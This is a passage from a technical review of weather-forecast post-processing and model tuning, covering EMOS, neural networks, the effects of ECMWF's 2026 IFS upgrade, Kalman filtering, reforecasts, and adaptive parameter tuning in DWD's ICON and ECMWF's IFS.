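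The full network improved on the raw ensemble by 29 per cent with one year of training data and by 33 per cent with nine. Part of this gain was easy to achieve because the archived forecasts were on a grid of roughly 35 by 55 km, and Rasp and Lerch interpolated them to the stations without adjusting for height. Boosted EMOS is a stricter comparison, and the network's lead over it was only 0.02 to 0.03 °C. Some of that lead may come from the choice of score, because the network was trained on the CRPS while boosted EMOS used maximum likelihood.

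Boosted EMOS achieved most of the network's improvement over plain EMOS, and because it is linear, a meteorologist can still read each station's equation, although there are hundreds. With nine years of training data, the network was the best method at 73.5 per cent of stations. Local methods tended to do better at coastal and offshore stations, particularly with one year of training data, perhaps because errors there are too specific to each site for a shared network to capture.

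### What shuffling the inputs reveals

The trained network has 24,116 parameters, too many to interpret one by one. Rasp and Lerch therefore used the shuffling test that Taillardat and colleagues had applied to forests to measure how much the network relied on each input.

In a linear network without station vectors, the most important inputs after the forecast temperature were the altitudes of the station and of the model's terrain. This makes sense because nothing else corrected for the height difference. When Rasp and Lerch added station vectors, the station's altitude became less important, apparently because the vectors now held the same information. An input's measured importance therefore depends on the network, and can fall even if the input's effect on the weather is unchanged.

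Other important inputs were sunlight at the ground and humidity about 1.5 km up, which Rasp and Lerch think the network used as a sign of cloud. The forecasts were for midnight UTC, when Germany is dark, so the sunlight must be from the preceding daytime. The spread of the temperature forecasts mattered little. It had a correlation of only 0.15 with the forecast error, and the network nearly doubled it, mostly by adding to it rather than scaling it.

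Shuffling is less reliable when inputs are correlated. If the temperature at the ground is shuffled but the temperature a few hundred metres up is not, some cases will combine 25 °C at the ground with −10 °C just above it. The network never met such a combination in training, so its output there means little. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) found that shuffling can be very misleading for networks and forests with correlated inputs, but not for linear models. In a linear model, the expected rise in squared error is simply

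2 × coefficient² × variance of the input.

Even then, the result depends on the coefficient, which can differ between equations that give the same forecasts. The two equations in the MOS example with ground and upper temperatures gave identical forecasts, but their coefficients for the ground temperature were 0.125 and 2.125. Measured by shuffling, that temperature would be 289 times as important in the second equation as in the first.

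An input can also look unimportant because a correlated one supplies the same information. *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part I* (2022) recommends checking for this by leaving the most important input shuffled while testing the others, then also leaving the next most important shuffled, and so on. Another approach is to shuffle an input only among cases in which the correlated input has similar values. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), this avoids most impossible combinations but can greatly understate the importance of correlated inputs. This restricted shuffling estimates how much accuracy would fall if someone dropped the input and refitted the model, not how much the existing model uses the input. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes shuffles that keep the altered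 cases close to the original data, and reports that they identify the truly important inputs much better.

All these measures give the size of an input's influence but not its direction. A meteorologist cannot tell from sunlight's high rank whether ECMWF's forecasts are too warm or too cold after a sunny day, or which part of the model causes the error.

### Wind gusts and a weather service's own regressions

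In *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2026) tested the network against a more demanding benchmark, ModelMIX, a MOS system developed at Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD). ModelMIX derives about 300 predictors from 56 model variables. It fits separate regressions for each hour and, except for the strongest gusts, for each station. It then converts the predicted gust speeds into probabilities of exceeding warning thresholds.

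The forecasts came from DWD's high-resolution 20-member ensemble and covered 170 stations up to 21 hours ahead. The main test was of the forecast probability of a gust above 25 knots (about 46 km/h). Primo and colleagues scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the gust occurred and 0 if not.

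ModelMIX did better than EMOS, and the network did better than ModelMIX except in the first few hours, when ModelMIX had the advantage of using the latest station readings. With the same readings, the network was slightly ahead in those hours too. But the difference between the network and ModelMIX was small compared with what both gained over the raw ensemble. As with boosted EMOS, a linear method with many predictors came close to the network.

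Primo and colleagues also tested whether old forecasts remain useful for training after the weather model has changed. In 2017, DWD changed how it prepares the ensemble's starting conditions, and in February 2021 it replaced the model itself. They gave the network an extra input for each of these changes, set to 0 before the change and 1 after. For forecasts from July 2022 to June 2023, training on data since 2017 worked slightly better than training only on the new model's 17 months. In preliminary tests, EMOS did better with only the data since the latest change, probably because it needs so few cases that the old model's errors hurt it more than the extra data help.

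Training one network for all lead times and both daily forecast runs gave it 38 times as many cases but improved the forecasts only slightly. Forecasts for neighbouring hours share much of their error, so the additional cases probably held far less new information than the same number of independent cases would have.

DWD has not yet switched to neural networks for its main station forecasts. *Modernization of the seamless point-based forecasting system MOSMIX using AI* (Schröder, Brune and Trepte, 2026) describes a planned successor to MOSMIX, the service's operational MOS. MOSMIX has millions of equations, which now limit its further development. The prototype extends the idea of station vectors to a grid. Its preliminary gust forecasts are comparable to those of MOSMIX, so its advantage for now is that it can also forecast between stations.

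*Improvements to the post-processing of weather forecasts using machine learning* (2026) found lower errors with a method based on decision trees than with the neural networks it tested in a Japanese trial at 18 locations, though it did not rule out that better networks would do best.

### Places without observations

The 2018 network has a vector only for each station in its training data, so it has none for a place without a thermometer. EMOS coefficients fitted at one station raise a similar problem, because someone must decide where else to use them. Mária Lakatos compared solutions in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, released in September 2026. The data were again two-day ECMWF forecasts for Germany from 2007 to 2016, with 2016 as the test year. Lakatos withheld the observations from 30 of the 99 temperature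 stations and 53 of the 182 wind stations to simulate places without instruments.

EMOS came in three versions. The regional version used one equation everywhere. The grouped version sorted stations into groups by their recent forecasts and gave each new place the equation of the most similar group. The local version gave each new place the equation of the most similar station.

The networks had no station vectors, so they could make a forecast for any place with the required inputs. One was a simple network like Rasp and Lerch's. Another, a graph network, combined information from stations within 50 km of each other. The third, a transformer, compared every station with every other and learned how much weight to give each. The table shows the CRPS when all methods could use the full set of more than 40 inputs, with boosted EMOS replacing ordinary EMOS.

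| Method | Temperature, observed stations (°C) | Temperature, withheld stations (°C) | Wind, observed stations (m/s) | Wind, withheld stations (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 1.141 | 1.102 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| Regional EMOS | 0.894 | 0.889 | 0.806 | 0.769 |
| Grouped EMOS | 0.866 | 0.919 | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| Local EMOS | 0.782 | 1.066 | 0.595 | 1.204 |
| Simple network | 0.790 | 0.874 | 0.604 | 0.827 |
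| Graph network | 0.769 | 0.945 | 0.672 | 0.786 |
| Transformer | 0.760 | 0.869 | 0.574 | 0.840 |

Local EMOS was among the best methods at observed stations but the worst at withheld ones, where its wind forecasts were less accurate than the raw ensemble's. A correction fitted closely to one site can make forecasts worse at another. The transformer had the lowest error for both variables at observed stations, but only for temperature at withheld ones, where the error of regional EMOS was just 0.02 °C higher.

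For wind, the full set of inputs cut the simple network's CRPS from 0.855 to 0.604 m/s at observed stations, but only from 0.841 to 0.827 at withheld ones. This may be because the extra inputs included latitude, longitude and altitude. With only 129 stations in training, a network can use these to identify each station and memorise its errors, which doesn't improve forecasts at other stations.

When the methods could use only the ensemble's mean and standard deviation, regional EMOS gave the best temperature forecasts at withheld stations, with a CRPS of 0.971 °C after training on 30 days of data. The networks, trained on about nine years, scored between 0.989 and 1.015 °C. The networks' advantage for temperature therefore depended on the additional inputs.

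The graph network did especially badly at Feldberg, a station at 1,490 m in the Black Forest, because it linked stations by distance and ignored their height. With only 30 withheld temperature stations and a single split, one such station can noticeably affect the average. Lakatos also blended the transformer's temperature forecasts with those of local EMOS, using separate weights for low, medium and high stations. This lowered the CRPS at withheld stations from 0.869 to 0.861 °C, whereas a blend with the same weights everywhere did slightly worse than the transformer alone.

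Better descriptions of a site may help more than a different network. *Earth observation embeddings are effective subgrid descriptors for probabilistic weather downscaling* (Sousa, Tebbutt and colleagues, 2026) replaced the learned station vector with 16 numbers derived from satellite images of the surrounding 640 m. Because these images cover all land, they can also describe places without a weather station. The researchers trained a network to estimate station readings from ERA5's coarse grid in five regions of the world, and tested it at stations and in a year excluded from training. Compared with a version given only terrain data, the satellite data improved the CRPS skill by 11.5 per cent for temperature and 6.2 per cent for wind. The satellite data also helped when forecasts from Aurora, an AI model, replaced ERA5.

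Another experiment simulated the gradual construction of a station network in Norway. Before any Norwegian station had supplied data, the version with satellite data estimated wind speed more accurately than interpolation from ERA5 did. The terrain-only version did not reach the same accuracy even after six years of Norwegian observations.

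## ECMWF's model upgrade of May 2026 and the corrections fitted before it

A correction has to work for new forecasts as well as new places, and those forecasts may come from a different version of the weather model. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced version (or "cycle") 49r1 of the IFS with 50r1. In *Confirmation* (2026), the notice that fixed the date, ECMWF warned users that the changes could "critically impact your processing chains". Any correction fitted before that day describes the errors of a version that ECMWF no longer runs.

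### What changed near the ground

In *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026), ECMWF staff report that the upgrade improved ensemble forecasts of temperature, humidity and cloud by 1–5 per cent but made temperature forecasts in the tropics 1–5 per cent worse. An earlier evaluation by Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling, in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, put the worsening in the tropics at 1–2 per cent and traced it to a shift in the bias that left the forecasts slightly too cold over land.

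Averages like these are of little use for judging a single town. If a model's bias there goes from −1 °C to +1 °C, its root-mean-square error may not change, but a +1 °C correction fitted before the change will make the forecast 2 °C too warm.

For wind, ECMWF cut the ensemble's spread by 15 per cent because it considered the old spread excessive. The raw wind forecasts then scored 1–3 per cent worse on CRPS against station readings, although the error of the ensemble mean fell slightly. Polichtchouk and colleagues found that most of the loss disappeared once they allowed for representativeness error. Station forecasts still have to account for that error, and an EMOS equation fitted before the upgrade will now underestimate it. If the equation is variance = 1 + 2 × S² and S² falls from 2 to 1.7, the predicted variance drops from 5 to 4.4. The margin of error is then 6 per cent narrower,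 even if the forecast is no more accurate than before.

The change to rainfall was harder to correct for, because it altered the meaning of a predictor. ECMWF's rainfall correction, ecPoint, uses the forecast for a grid box to estimate what a gauge somewhere in that box might measure. It sorts forecasts into groups with a decision tree and multiplies the rainfall by factors that depend on the group. The tree first splits forecasts by the share of rain that is convective, meaning that it comes from the model's formula for showers and thunderstorms. In 50r1 this formula ordinarily passes 40 per cent of its rain and snow to the part of the model that handles large-scale cloud, so that the wind can carry it inland.

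If 8 mm of a 10 mm forecast is convective, the convective share is 0.8, which the old tree would typically put in its top class, above 0.75. If 40 per cent of that convective rain now counts as large-scale, the share falls to 0.48, and the same weather is placed two classes lower and given the wrong factors. ECMWF therefore had to restructure the trees, according to its *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). They grew from about 400 final groups to about 1,400, and the minimum number of past cases per group rose from about 200 to 2,000. ECMWF also added the dryness of the air near the ground as a predictor, because tests of both versions showed that the model forecast too much rain in dry air.

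### When an old correction does harm

Suppose the old version was on average 1.5 °C too cold for a town. On a day that reached 10 °C, it typically forecast 8.5 °C, and a correction of +1.5 °C removed the error. If the upgrade removes the cold bias, the raw forecast becomes an accurate 10 °C, and the same correction raises it to 11.5 °C, which is 1.5 °C too warm.

An upgrade that removes only part of the bias may also make the correction harmful. If the new version is 1 °C too cold, the old correction leaves the forecast 0.5 °C too warm, which is still an improvement. If the new version is only 0.5 °C too cold, the correction leaves the forecast 1 °C too warm, which is worse than the raw output. In general, an old constant correction helps only if more than half of the old bias remains, which here means more than 0.75 °C.

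### Short windows and long archives

A sliding window replaces the old forecasts automatically. With a 40-day window, the correction in the example falls from 1.5 to 0.75 °C after 20 days and reaches zero after 40. For a ten-day forecast, both changes come ten days later.

Users could have avoided most of this delay by saving test forecasts. ECMWF announced in *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026) that the new version was running in parallel with the old one, with data available from the run of 18 February. That gave users 83 days before the switch, enough to fill the 60-day windows of the 2025 wind study. But ECMWF kept the test files for only about five days, so anyone who started saving them late lost the earlier ones.

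A short window gives a less precise estimate of the correction, even when nothing changes, because it contains few cases. If the random error on a typical day is 2 °C and the days are independent, the average of 40 days has an expected squared error of 4/40, or 0.1. The average of 320 days from before the upgrade has an expected squared error of only 4/320, or 0.0125, plus the square of whatever shift the upgrade caused. The old archive is therefore better unless the shift is more than about 0.3 °C.

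Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, tested this trade-off with real forecasts. They fitted EMOS to ECMWF temperature forecasts up to three days ahead at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, the Alpine foreland and the mountains. Their data ran from March 2010 to March 2019 and included an upgrade on 8 March 2016, when ECMWF refined the ensemble's grid and so changed the height of its terrain. They compared four ways of choosing and using the training data:

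- A plain sliding window used the latest 40 days.
- A damped window used the same days, but allowed the coefficients to move only one small step from the previous day's values.
- An extended window added the 81 days around the same date in earlier years, going back up to four years.
- A seasonal model used four years of data at once, with coefficients that followed a smooth curve through the year. The researchers fitted it only once for each test period.

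The extended window and the seasonal model improved the CRPS by about 3–5 per cent (in the median) over the plain window. The damped window helped little in the lowlands and did worse than the plain one in the mountains.

The seasonal model faced its hardest test in the two years after the upgrade, because all of its training data came from the old version. It still kept its advantage in the plains and foreland. In the mountains, where the new terrain mattered most, neither of the methods with long archives did better than the plain window. Both regained their advantage there in a later test, when the training data included forecasts from both versions.

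This evidence comes from one upgrade and one variable, and Lang and colleagues say that other upgrades may turn out differently. EMOS did better without the old forecasts in the German gust study, but that study had 17 months of new forecasts, which is plenty for fitting four coefficients.

A long archive can also span more than one upgrade. Roberts, Ingleby and colleagues, in *IFS upgrade improves near-surface wind and temperature forecasts*, describe version 49r1, which ECMWF introduced in November 2024. On 12 May 2026, a two-year archive, the length that worked best for temperature in ECMWF's test of EMOS, would have contained forecasts from two older versions and none from the new one.

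### Updating the correction every day

A Kalman filter adjusts the correction after each new observation instead of refitting it to a block of days. Kalnay describes it for regression coefficients, but the steps are easiest to follow for a single constant. The filter keeps the current correction and a variance P, which measures how uncertain that correction is. Each day it does the following:

1. Add a small amount Q to P, because the true bias may have changed since yesterday.
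2. Compute the gain, P / (P + r), where r is the variance of the random daily error.
3. Subtract the corrected forecast from the observation, multiply the difference by the gain, and add the result to the correction.
4. Multiply P by (1 − gain), because the new observation has reduced the uncertainty.

Suppose P is 0.40, Q is 0.044 and r is 4. Adding Q raises P to 0.444, so the gain is 0.444/4.444, or 0.1. On the first day after the upgrade, the corrected forecast is 1.5 °C too warm, so the correction falls by 0.15 to 1.35 °C. P then returns to 0.40, so the gain stays at 0.1. The table shows how much too warm the forecast remains, leaving out random errors and any delay from lead time.

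| Days since the upgrade | Fixed correction (°C) | 40-day window (°C) | Kalman filter (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.02 |

The filter adapts faster than the 40-day window because it gives recent days more weight, but random errors also affect it more. With these settings, they typically move the correction by 0.46 °C, compared with 0.32 °C for the window. A larger Q would speed up the adjustment and increase the noise.

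In Kalnay's 1997 comparison, a Kalman filter with one predictor had an error of 3.07 K. An ordinary regression with the same predictor had an error of 2.67 K, but it was fitted to the same days on which it was scored, so no forecaster could have used it at the time. The difference of 0.40 K is therefore an upper estimate of how much accuracy the filter lost by learning as data arrived. The comparison did not test the filter on a model upgrade, when its ability to adapt quickly should help most.

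### Rerunning old dates

Reforecasts are new forecasts for old dates. A weather centre runs its current model from the starting states of, say, the past 20 years, which gives a long archive of forecasts from the same model version. *Correcting for Model Changes in Statistical Postprocessing*, by Demaeyer and Vannitsem (2019), reviews studies of reforecasts by the American meteorologist Tom Hamill and others. The benefits it lists include better corrections for rare events and much better forecasts several weeks ahead.

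Rerunning past dates helps with rare events because it provides more cases. If a centre reruns two dates a week over 20 years, each station has about 2,080 cases, and an event that happens on one day in 100 should appear about 21 times. In 83 days of test forecasts, it would probably appear once or not at all.

With ten ensemble members, those 2,080 dates require 20,800 model runs, which the centre must repeat after each upgrade. Demaeyer and Vannitsem call this much computation prohibitive, though possibly justified, and note that both ECMWF and the US National Weather Service produce hundreds of reforecasts every week. ECMWF kept the same reforecast dates and ensemble size for 50r1. Researchers can also use existing archives. *Operational convection-permitting COSMO/ICON ensemble predictions at observation sites (CIENS)* (2025) describes one, EUPPBench, which combines two years of ECMWF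 forecasts with 20 years of reforecasts and European station readings.

Reforecasts may still miss part of an upgrade. Version 50r1 changed how ECMWF prepares its operational analysis but not the reanalysis. A reforecast that starts from the reanalysis therefore has the new model's errors but not any errors from the new analysis.

### Adjusting the old equation

Demaeyer and Vannitsem looked for a way to update a correction without rerunning the model. They used a form of MOS with

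corrected forecast = α + β × forecast,

where β is the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the forecasts, and α makes the two averages agree. An upgrade changes these coefficients only through the average and spread of the forecasts. If someone can calculate how the upgrade shifts those two numbers, the new equation follows.

Suppose the observations average 10 °C with a standard deviation of 6, and the old forecasts average 8 °C with a standard deviation of 5. Then β is 1.2 and α is 0.4. If the new forecasts average 9 °C with a standard deviation of 6, β becomes 1 and α becomes 1. The old equation would turn the new average forecast into 11.2 °C, which is 1.2 °C too warm.

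The shift can be estimated by treating the upgrade as a small change to the model's equations. For each old forecast, a simplified linear version of the model calculates how far the change would have moved it, and averaging over many forecasts gives the new average and spread. The method was tested on a toy atmosphere with two layers. One setting of the toy model served as reality, and the "old" and "new" models had slightly wrong values for friction or for the rate of cooling. The old correction failed completely on the new model. For forecasts up to four days ahead, the adjusted correction was almost as good as one fitted directly to the new model's forecasts. Beyond four days, no correction helped.

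The toy upgrade was an especially hard case for the old correction, so the correction's failure there need not contradict the results of Lang and colleagues. The upgrade halved the error in the parameter, for example by moving friction from 0.12 to 0.11 when the true value was 0.10. If the bias also halved, the old correction would be exactly at the break-even point, where it no longer helps. At a real station, much of the bias comes from the local terrain and surroundings, and most upgrades don't change that part of the bias.

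The method has little practical use so far. In the toy model, just 20 reforecasts also gave good coefficients, and Demaeyer and Vannitsem concede that their approach cannot really compete with that. The method also requires a linear version of the model and an upgrade that can be written as a small mathematical change. Version 50r1 introduced new ocean and sea-ice models, which would be very hard to write that way.

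### AI models that start from the new analysis

When ECMWF upgrades the IFS, an AI model's input changes but its weights do not. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new analysis worsened forecasts from both existing versions of the AIFS. ECMWF therefore had to retrain its AI models and release them on the same day as the new IFS.

It had five months of data from early versions of 50r1. In an extra round of fine-tuning on these data alone, the network either overfitted those five months or failed to learn the new behaviour, depending on the size of the training steps. Mixing the new data with the older operational data in the last stages of training worked better. This resembles the result of Lang and colleagues, since old data remained useful while new data were scarce.

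The retrained AIFS did better than its predecessor when both started from the new analysis. ECMWF also compared the two for January to March 2026 with each version starting from its own analysis, and the new version's temperature errors in the Arctic were up to 30 per cent larger than the old one's. The new IFS represents snow on sea ice, which changes the temperature near the surface, and the retrained network had not fully adapted to this. Part of the increase in error may come from scoring each version against a different analysis. Chantry and colleagues found the increase less evident when they scored the forecasts against observations.

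Google faced the same problem with WeatherNext 3. To give the model as much data from the new version as possible, Rasp and colleagues trained it on experimental 50r1 data from 20 January to 11 May 2026, followed by operational data up to 30 June. Nearly a third of these 162 days came after the switch.

They then compared it with other AI models from 1 July to 11 August. WeatherNext 3 did best overall, but they did not test a copy trained without the 50r1 data, so the benefit of those data is unknown. Results from the other models are mixed. WeatherNext 2 had seen no 50r1 data, yet its temperature forecasts for stations were about as good as those of the retrained AIFS ensemble. A six-week summer test would not reveal problems with snow on Arctic sea ice in winter, and WeatherNext 3's training data contained no 50r1 analyses for dates between July and mid-January.

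## Tuning the physical models of Germany's weather service and ECMWF

ECMWF adapted its AI models to the new analysis by training them on more data. Developers can adjust less in a physical model, because they cannot change the equations of motion to suit the observations. They can change the parameters in its formulas for soil, plants, snow, clouds and friction, and have usually done so by hand. Since 2022 Germany's weather service, DWD, has adjusted some of these parameters automatically, for each place and each forecast. ECMWF is adopting a slower version of the method, and its researchers are also testing a neural network that corrects the physical model while the forecast runs.

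### One value for the whole globe

*ICON Namelists*, from Germany's climate computing centre, DKRZ, lists settings for DWD's model, ICON. By default, rain from a shower cloud starts to evaporate where the relative humidity is below 75 per cent over land and 85 per cent over the sea. Another setting, for overcast skies, is described as an "unphysical ad-hoc parameter to improve the cloud cover in the Mediterranean", although this setting has a single value for the model's entire area.

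Such numbers are hard to set by hand because they interact. Three candidate values for each of 20 parameters give about 3.5 billion combinations. *Simultaneous optimization of 20 key parameters* describes manual tuning as potentially "a maze of subjective choices" and presents an automatic search for parameter values in OpenIFS, a version of ECMWF's model for outside researchers. The search ran some 2,000 forecasts, in about 100 steps with about 20 ensemble members each. DWD's guide, *ICON model parameters suitable for model tuning* (Schlemmer, Zängl and colleagues, 2022), warns against varying parameters blindly.

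Even the best global value for a parameter may suit few places well. Arduini, Raoult and colleagues, in *Improving forecast model parameters with data assimilation increments*, give the example of stomatal resistance, which measures how strongly leaves resist losing water. The IFS sets it by plant type, so evergreen broadleaf trees have similar values everywhere, although real trees adapt to their climate. Schmederer and colleagues had the same problem when a new soil setting improved the model's results at night in Falkenberg but made the model too cold over much of Germany.

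### Adaptive tuning in ICON

DWD's method uses data assimilation, the step that produces each new analysis. The analysis increment is the analysis minus the short forecast that went into it. If the short forecast gives 14 °C and the analysis 14.5 °C, the increment is +0.5 °C. A single increment may reflect only a misplaced front, but if the increments at one place stay positive for days, the model is probably too cold there.

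*Reducing systematic forecast errors by coupling uncertain model parameters to data assimilation* (Zängl, 2022) describes the procedure. Every three hours, ICON collects the increments of temperature, humidity and wind speed at its lowest level and smooths them over about two and a half days. It then uses the smoothed values to adjust the parameters at each place for the next forecast.

| Persistent error | Parameters that ICON adjusts |
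|---|---|
| Temperature or humidity | Resistance of leaves and bare soil to evaporation; in spring and autumn also leaf area and root depth |
| Daily temperature range | Heat capacity of the soil; heat conductivity of the soil and its surface layer |
| Temperature over snow | Share of sunlight that the snow reflects |
| Wind speed | Roughness of the vegetation; drag of small hills near the ground |

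A plain average of the increments would miss errors in the daily temperature range. If a model is too cold by day and too warm at night, the increments might be +0.5 °C at noon and −0.5 °C at midnight, which average zero. ICON therefore also computes an average weighted by time of day. With a weight of −1 at noon and +1 at midnight, the same increments average −0.5 °C, and a negative value means that the model's daily range is too small. The ECMWF forecasts that Schmederer and colleagues examined had this kind of error in the summer of 2017.

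The tuning cannot remove a bias completely, because a parameter stays away from its default only while some increment remains. Zängl reports that with the tuning on, the smoothed temperature increment is typically about a quarter of the remaining bias. Suppose a model is 2 °C too cold without tuning, and each degree of increment changes the parameters enough to warm the forecast by 4 °C. The bias then settles at 1 °C, because the increment is 0.25 °C and supplies the other 1 °C of warming. A stronger response would leave less bias but react more to chance errors.

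### Scores against stations and balloons

DWD introduced the temperature tuning in May 2022, together with the assimilation of station temperatures, which it had tried before without success. Zängl reports that root-mean-square error fell by about 5 per cent for temperature, humidity and wind speed near the ground. In Rasp and Lerch's test, EMOS with separate coefficients for each German station lowered the CRPS for temperature by 22 per cent. The two figures are based on different scores and models, but a large gap is plausible because a station correction also removes the difference between the temperature at the thermometer and that of its grid cell.

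Forecasts for the lower atmosphere also improved when compared with weather balloon measurements, though by less. Zängl takes this as a sign that the tuning corrects real model errors, not just the representativeness errors of surface stations.

The method works only where DWD assimilates the observations. In 2022 DWD did not use wind readings from most of Russia, which are reported in whole metres per second, so it had to switch off the friction tuning there. Schraff (2024) reports that DWD rejects wind readings from about 13 per cent of stations in its regional model because the small-scale terrain around them varies too much. DKRZ's list also recommends weakening the friction tuning in such terrain. The tuning therefore does little to improve wind forecasts in mountain valleys, where the raw forecast may be poor.

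The benefit also depends on the model. DWD extended the tuning in December 2024. *ICON-D2 Model Error Changes* (Fundel, 2025) reports that the main effects were in the global model. In ICON-D2, the regional model for central Europe, the change was nearly neutral and only slightly reduced the temperature bias.

### ECMWF's monthly maps

DWD's tuning gives each forecast a slightly different model, which Arduini and colleagues call a "model-of-the-day". They fear that future development would be guided more by recent weather and station readings than by the physics of the land surface. The tuning also complicates reforecasts, because parameters adjusted to this week's weather may not suit the same date in 2010.

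Arduini and colleagues instead applied the method to stored increments from a baseline experiment. This gave them two parameter maps for each day, which they combined into one. They then took the median of the daily maps for each month, so all July forecasts use the same July map.

The method multiplies each parameter by a factor. If an average increment of +0.5 °C multiplies stomatal resistance by 1.25, an increment of −0.5 °C divides it by 1.25. Higher resistance reduces evaporation and warms the air. In the July map, the method raised the resistance of tall vegetation in the northern Amazon and South-East Asia and lowered it in eastern Brazil.

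In forecasts from June to August 2024, the maps improved the CRPS for temperature at day 5 by about 10 per cent in the tropics and 4 per cent elsewhere, measured against station readings. Dew point forecasts hardly changed after the first day. Arduini and colleagues do not state which year's increments they used. If the increments came from 2024, the maps were based partly on weather from the test period, and the scores may be too favourable.

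A later test covered only one case, the heatwave of June 2026. A 36-hour forecast with the default parameters was up to 5 °C too cold in north-western France. The new maps reduced evaporation and heat flow into the soil, leaving more energy to warm the air, and more than halved the cold bias averaged over Europe. ECMWF is preparing to use the maps in the next version of the IFS.

These scores are for raw forecasts. Arduini and colleagues attribute the large improvement in CRPS mainly to smaller systematic biases, which a correction at each station would also reduce. Someone who already corrects the forecast for one town would therefore probably gain less from the new maps than these scores suggest.

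### A neural network inside the IFS

Adaptive tuning can only change parameters that the model already has. A neural network can also correct errors that no parameter controls. Farchi, Bocquet and colleagues (2024), in *Online model error correction with neural networks*, left the physics of the IFS unchanged and added the network's output during the forecast:

new state = physical model(old state) + network(state).

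The network has about 1.2 million weights and works on one column of the atmosphere at a time. It receives 412 weather values (the surface pressure, plus the temperature and two measures of the wind at each of 137 levels), along with the location, time of day and season. It returns a correction for each weather value.

Farchi and colleagues first trained the network on analysis increments from 1,370 days. They used a global grid of only 16 by 31 points, roughly 1,250 km apart, because earlier work had suggested that only large-scale model errors are predictable. This grid is too coarse to represent a single valley, so the network cannot correct errors specific to one.

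On later data, the network's estimates reduced the mean squared size of the increments by about a quarter for temperature, but by only 8 per cent for divergence, one of the wind measures. Temperature estimates were better in summer than in winter. Farchi and colleagues suggest that winter errors come more from misplaced fronts, while summer errors come more from regular faults, such as those in how the model represents the cold layer near the ground at night.

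They also tested whether a network trained to correct finished forecasts would work inside the model. One version received a short forecast and estimated its error, as post-processing does. The other received an analysis and estimated the error the model would build up over the next 12 hours. The two were about equally accurate on stored data. Inside the IFS, however, the post-processing version increased the error in forecasts of the large-scale flow about 5 km up in both hemispheres, while the other reduced it by 1–2 per cent.

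### Offline and online training

Offline training uses stored analyses and increments without running the weather model. Online training runs the model with the network inside it and adjusts the network's weights so the combined forecast fits the observations.

Offline training gives the network the error after 12 hours, but the model has to add the correction gradually. Farchi and colleagues divided it evenly over the time steps, which assumes that errors build up at a constant rate. Suppose a model is 0.6 °C too cold after 12 hours, so the correction adds 0.05 °C each hour. If any temperature difference grows by 10 per cent an hour, the hourly additions grow too and total 1.07 °C, making the forecast 0.47 °C too warm. The right correction would have been 0.028 °C an hour. Online training can learn this smaller correction because the overshoot appears as a mismatch with the observations.

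*Online model error correction with neural networks in the incremental 4D-Var framework* (2022) found online training more accurate than offline training in a simpler model. Farchi and colleagues then trained the network online in the IFS from June to August 2022, updating it with each new set of observations. This reduced temperature errors in the northern stratosphere by up to 30 per cent compared with offline training alone. Near the ground, temperature errors were about 1 per cent lower than in ECMWF's standard system in the northern hemisphere and up to 2 per cent lower in the tropics.

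These scores came from a network whose weights kept changing as it learned. In *Batched NN 4D-Var*, Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained this way still helps once its weights are fixed. They trained the network online on observations from 2024, then scored 183 forecasts spread over 2025.

Farchi and colleagues started with a network trained offline, which reduced errors in large-scale flow and temperature outside the tropics by up to about 4 per cent in 2025. The benefit peaked one or two days into the forecast and then faded. They continued the training online, working through 2024 in date order. With 48-hour blocks of observations, forecasts made during this training had errors more than 10 per cent lower for the large-scale flow up to day 3. Part of this gain came from hindsight, because the blocks included observations from after the forecasts had started.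 When they froze the weights and applied them to 2025, the forecasts became worse the longer the network had trained.

A network that learns in date order can adapt to the current season and lose what it learned earlier. Farchi and colleagues therefore shuffled the 48-hour blocks and averaged the weight changes from eight of them at each update. The forecasts for 2025 improved as this "batched" training went on. They also tended to improve with one block per update, but much less steadily.

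The winds about 5 km up had almost the same energy with and without the batched network, so the network was not smoothing out storms whose position is uncertain, which can lower a forecast's average error. The correction adds less than 3 per cent to the computation a forecast needs. But it made tropical forecasts worse, so Farchi and colleagues switched it off between 30°S and 30°N.

### How a correction spreads

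Suppose a model forecasts +0.5 °C and rain for a town where the air will be −0.5 °C. Post-processing can subtract 1 °C from the temperature, but the model has still produced rain and bare ground. If a change inside the model makes the air colder during the forecast, the precipitation can fall as snow. The snow then reflects sunlight, so the next day's forecast is colder too.

Improvements spread in this way in ECMWF's experiments. The monthly maps change only the land surface, but they improved forecasts of the large-scale flow about 5 km up and some forecasts for the stratosphere. The 2024 neural network did not correct humidity, cloud or rain, but forecasts of all three improved outside the tropics. Post-processing can also correct these quantities, but it needs observations and a fitted relation for each one.

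The improvement can also carry over into the next forecast, because each analysis starts from a short forecast. With the monthly maps, short forecasts for the tropics agreed better with satellite measurements of temperature in the lower atmosphere. These measurements are independent evidence because they were not used to set the parameters.

Harm can spread the same way. In the 2026 test, the largest remaining losses were in the tropics, even with the network switched off there. Effects from higher latitudes may have reached the tropics during the ten-day forecasts.

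### Compensating errors and the cost of testing

Tuning a parameter can hide a fault in another part of the model, which creates compensating errors. Suppose too much cloud makes the forecast for a region 2 °C too cold. Tuning can raise stomatal resistance until reduced evaporation warms the air by 2 °C. The temperature is then correct, but the air is too dry and the forecast still has too little sunshine. If developers later fix the cloud, the forecast becomes 2 °C too warm until someone lowers the resistance again, so a real improvement can look like a mistake.

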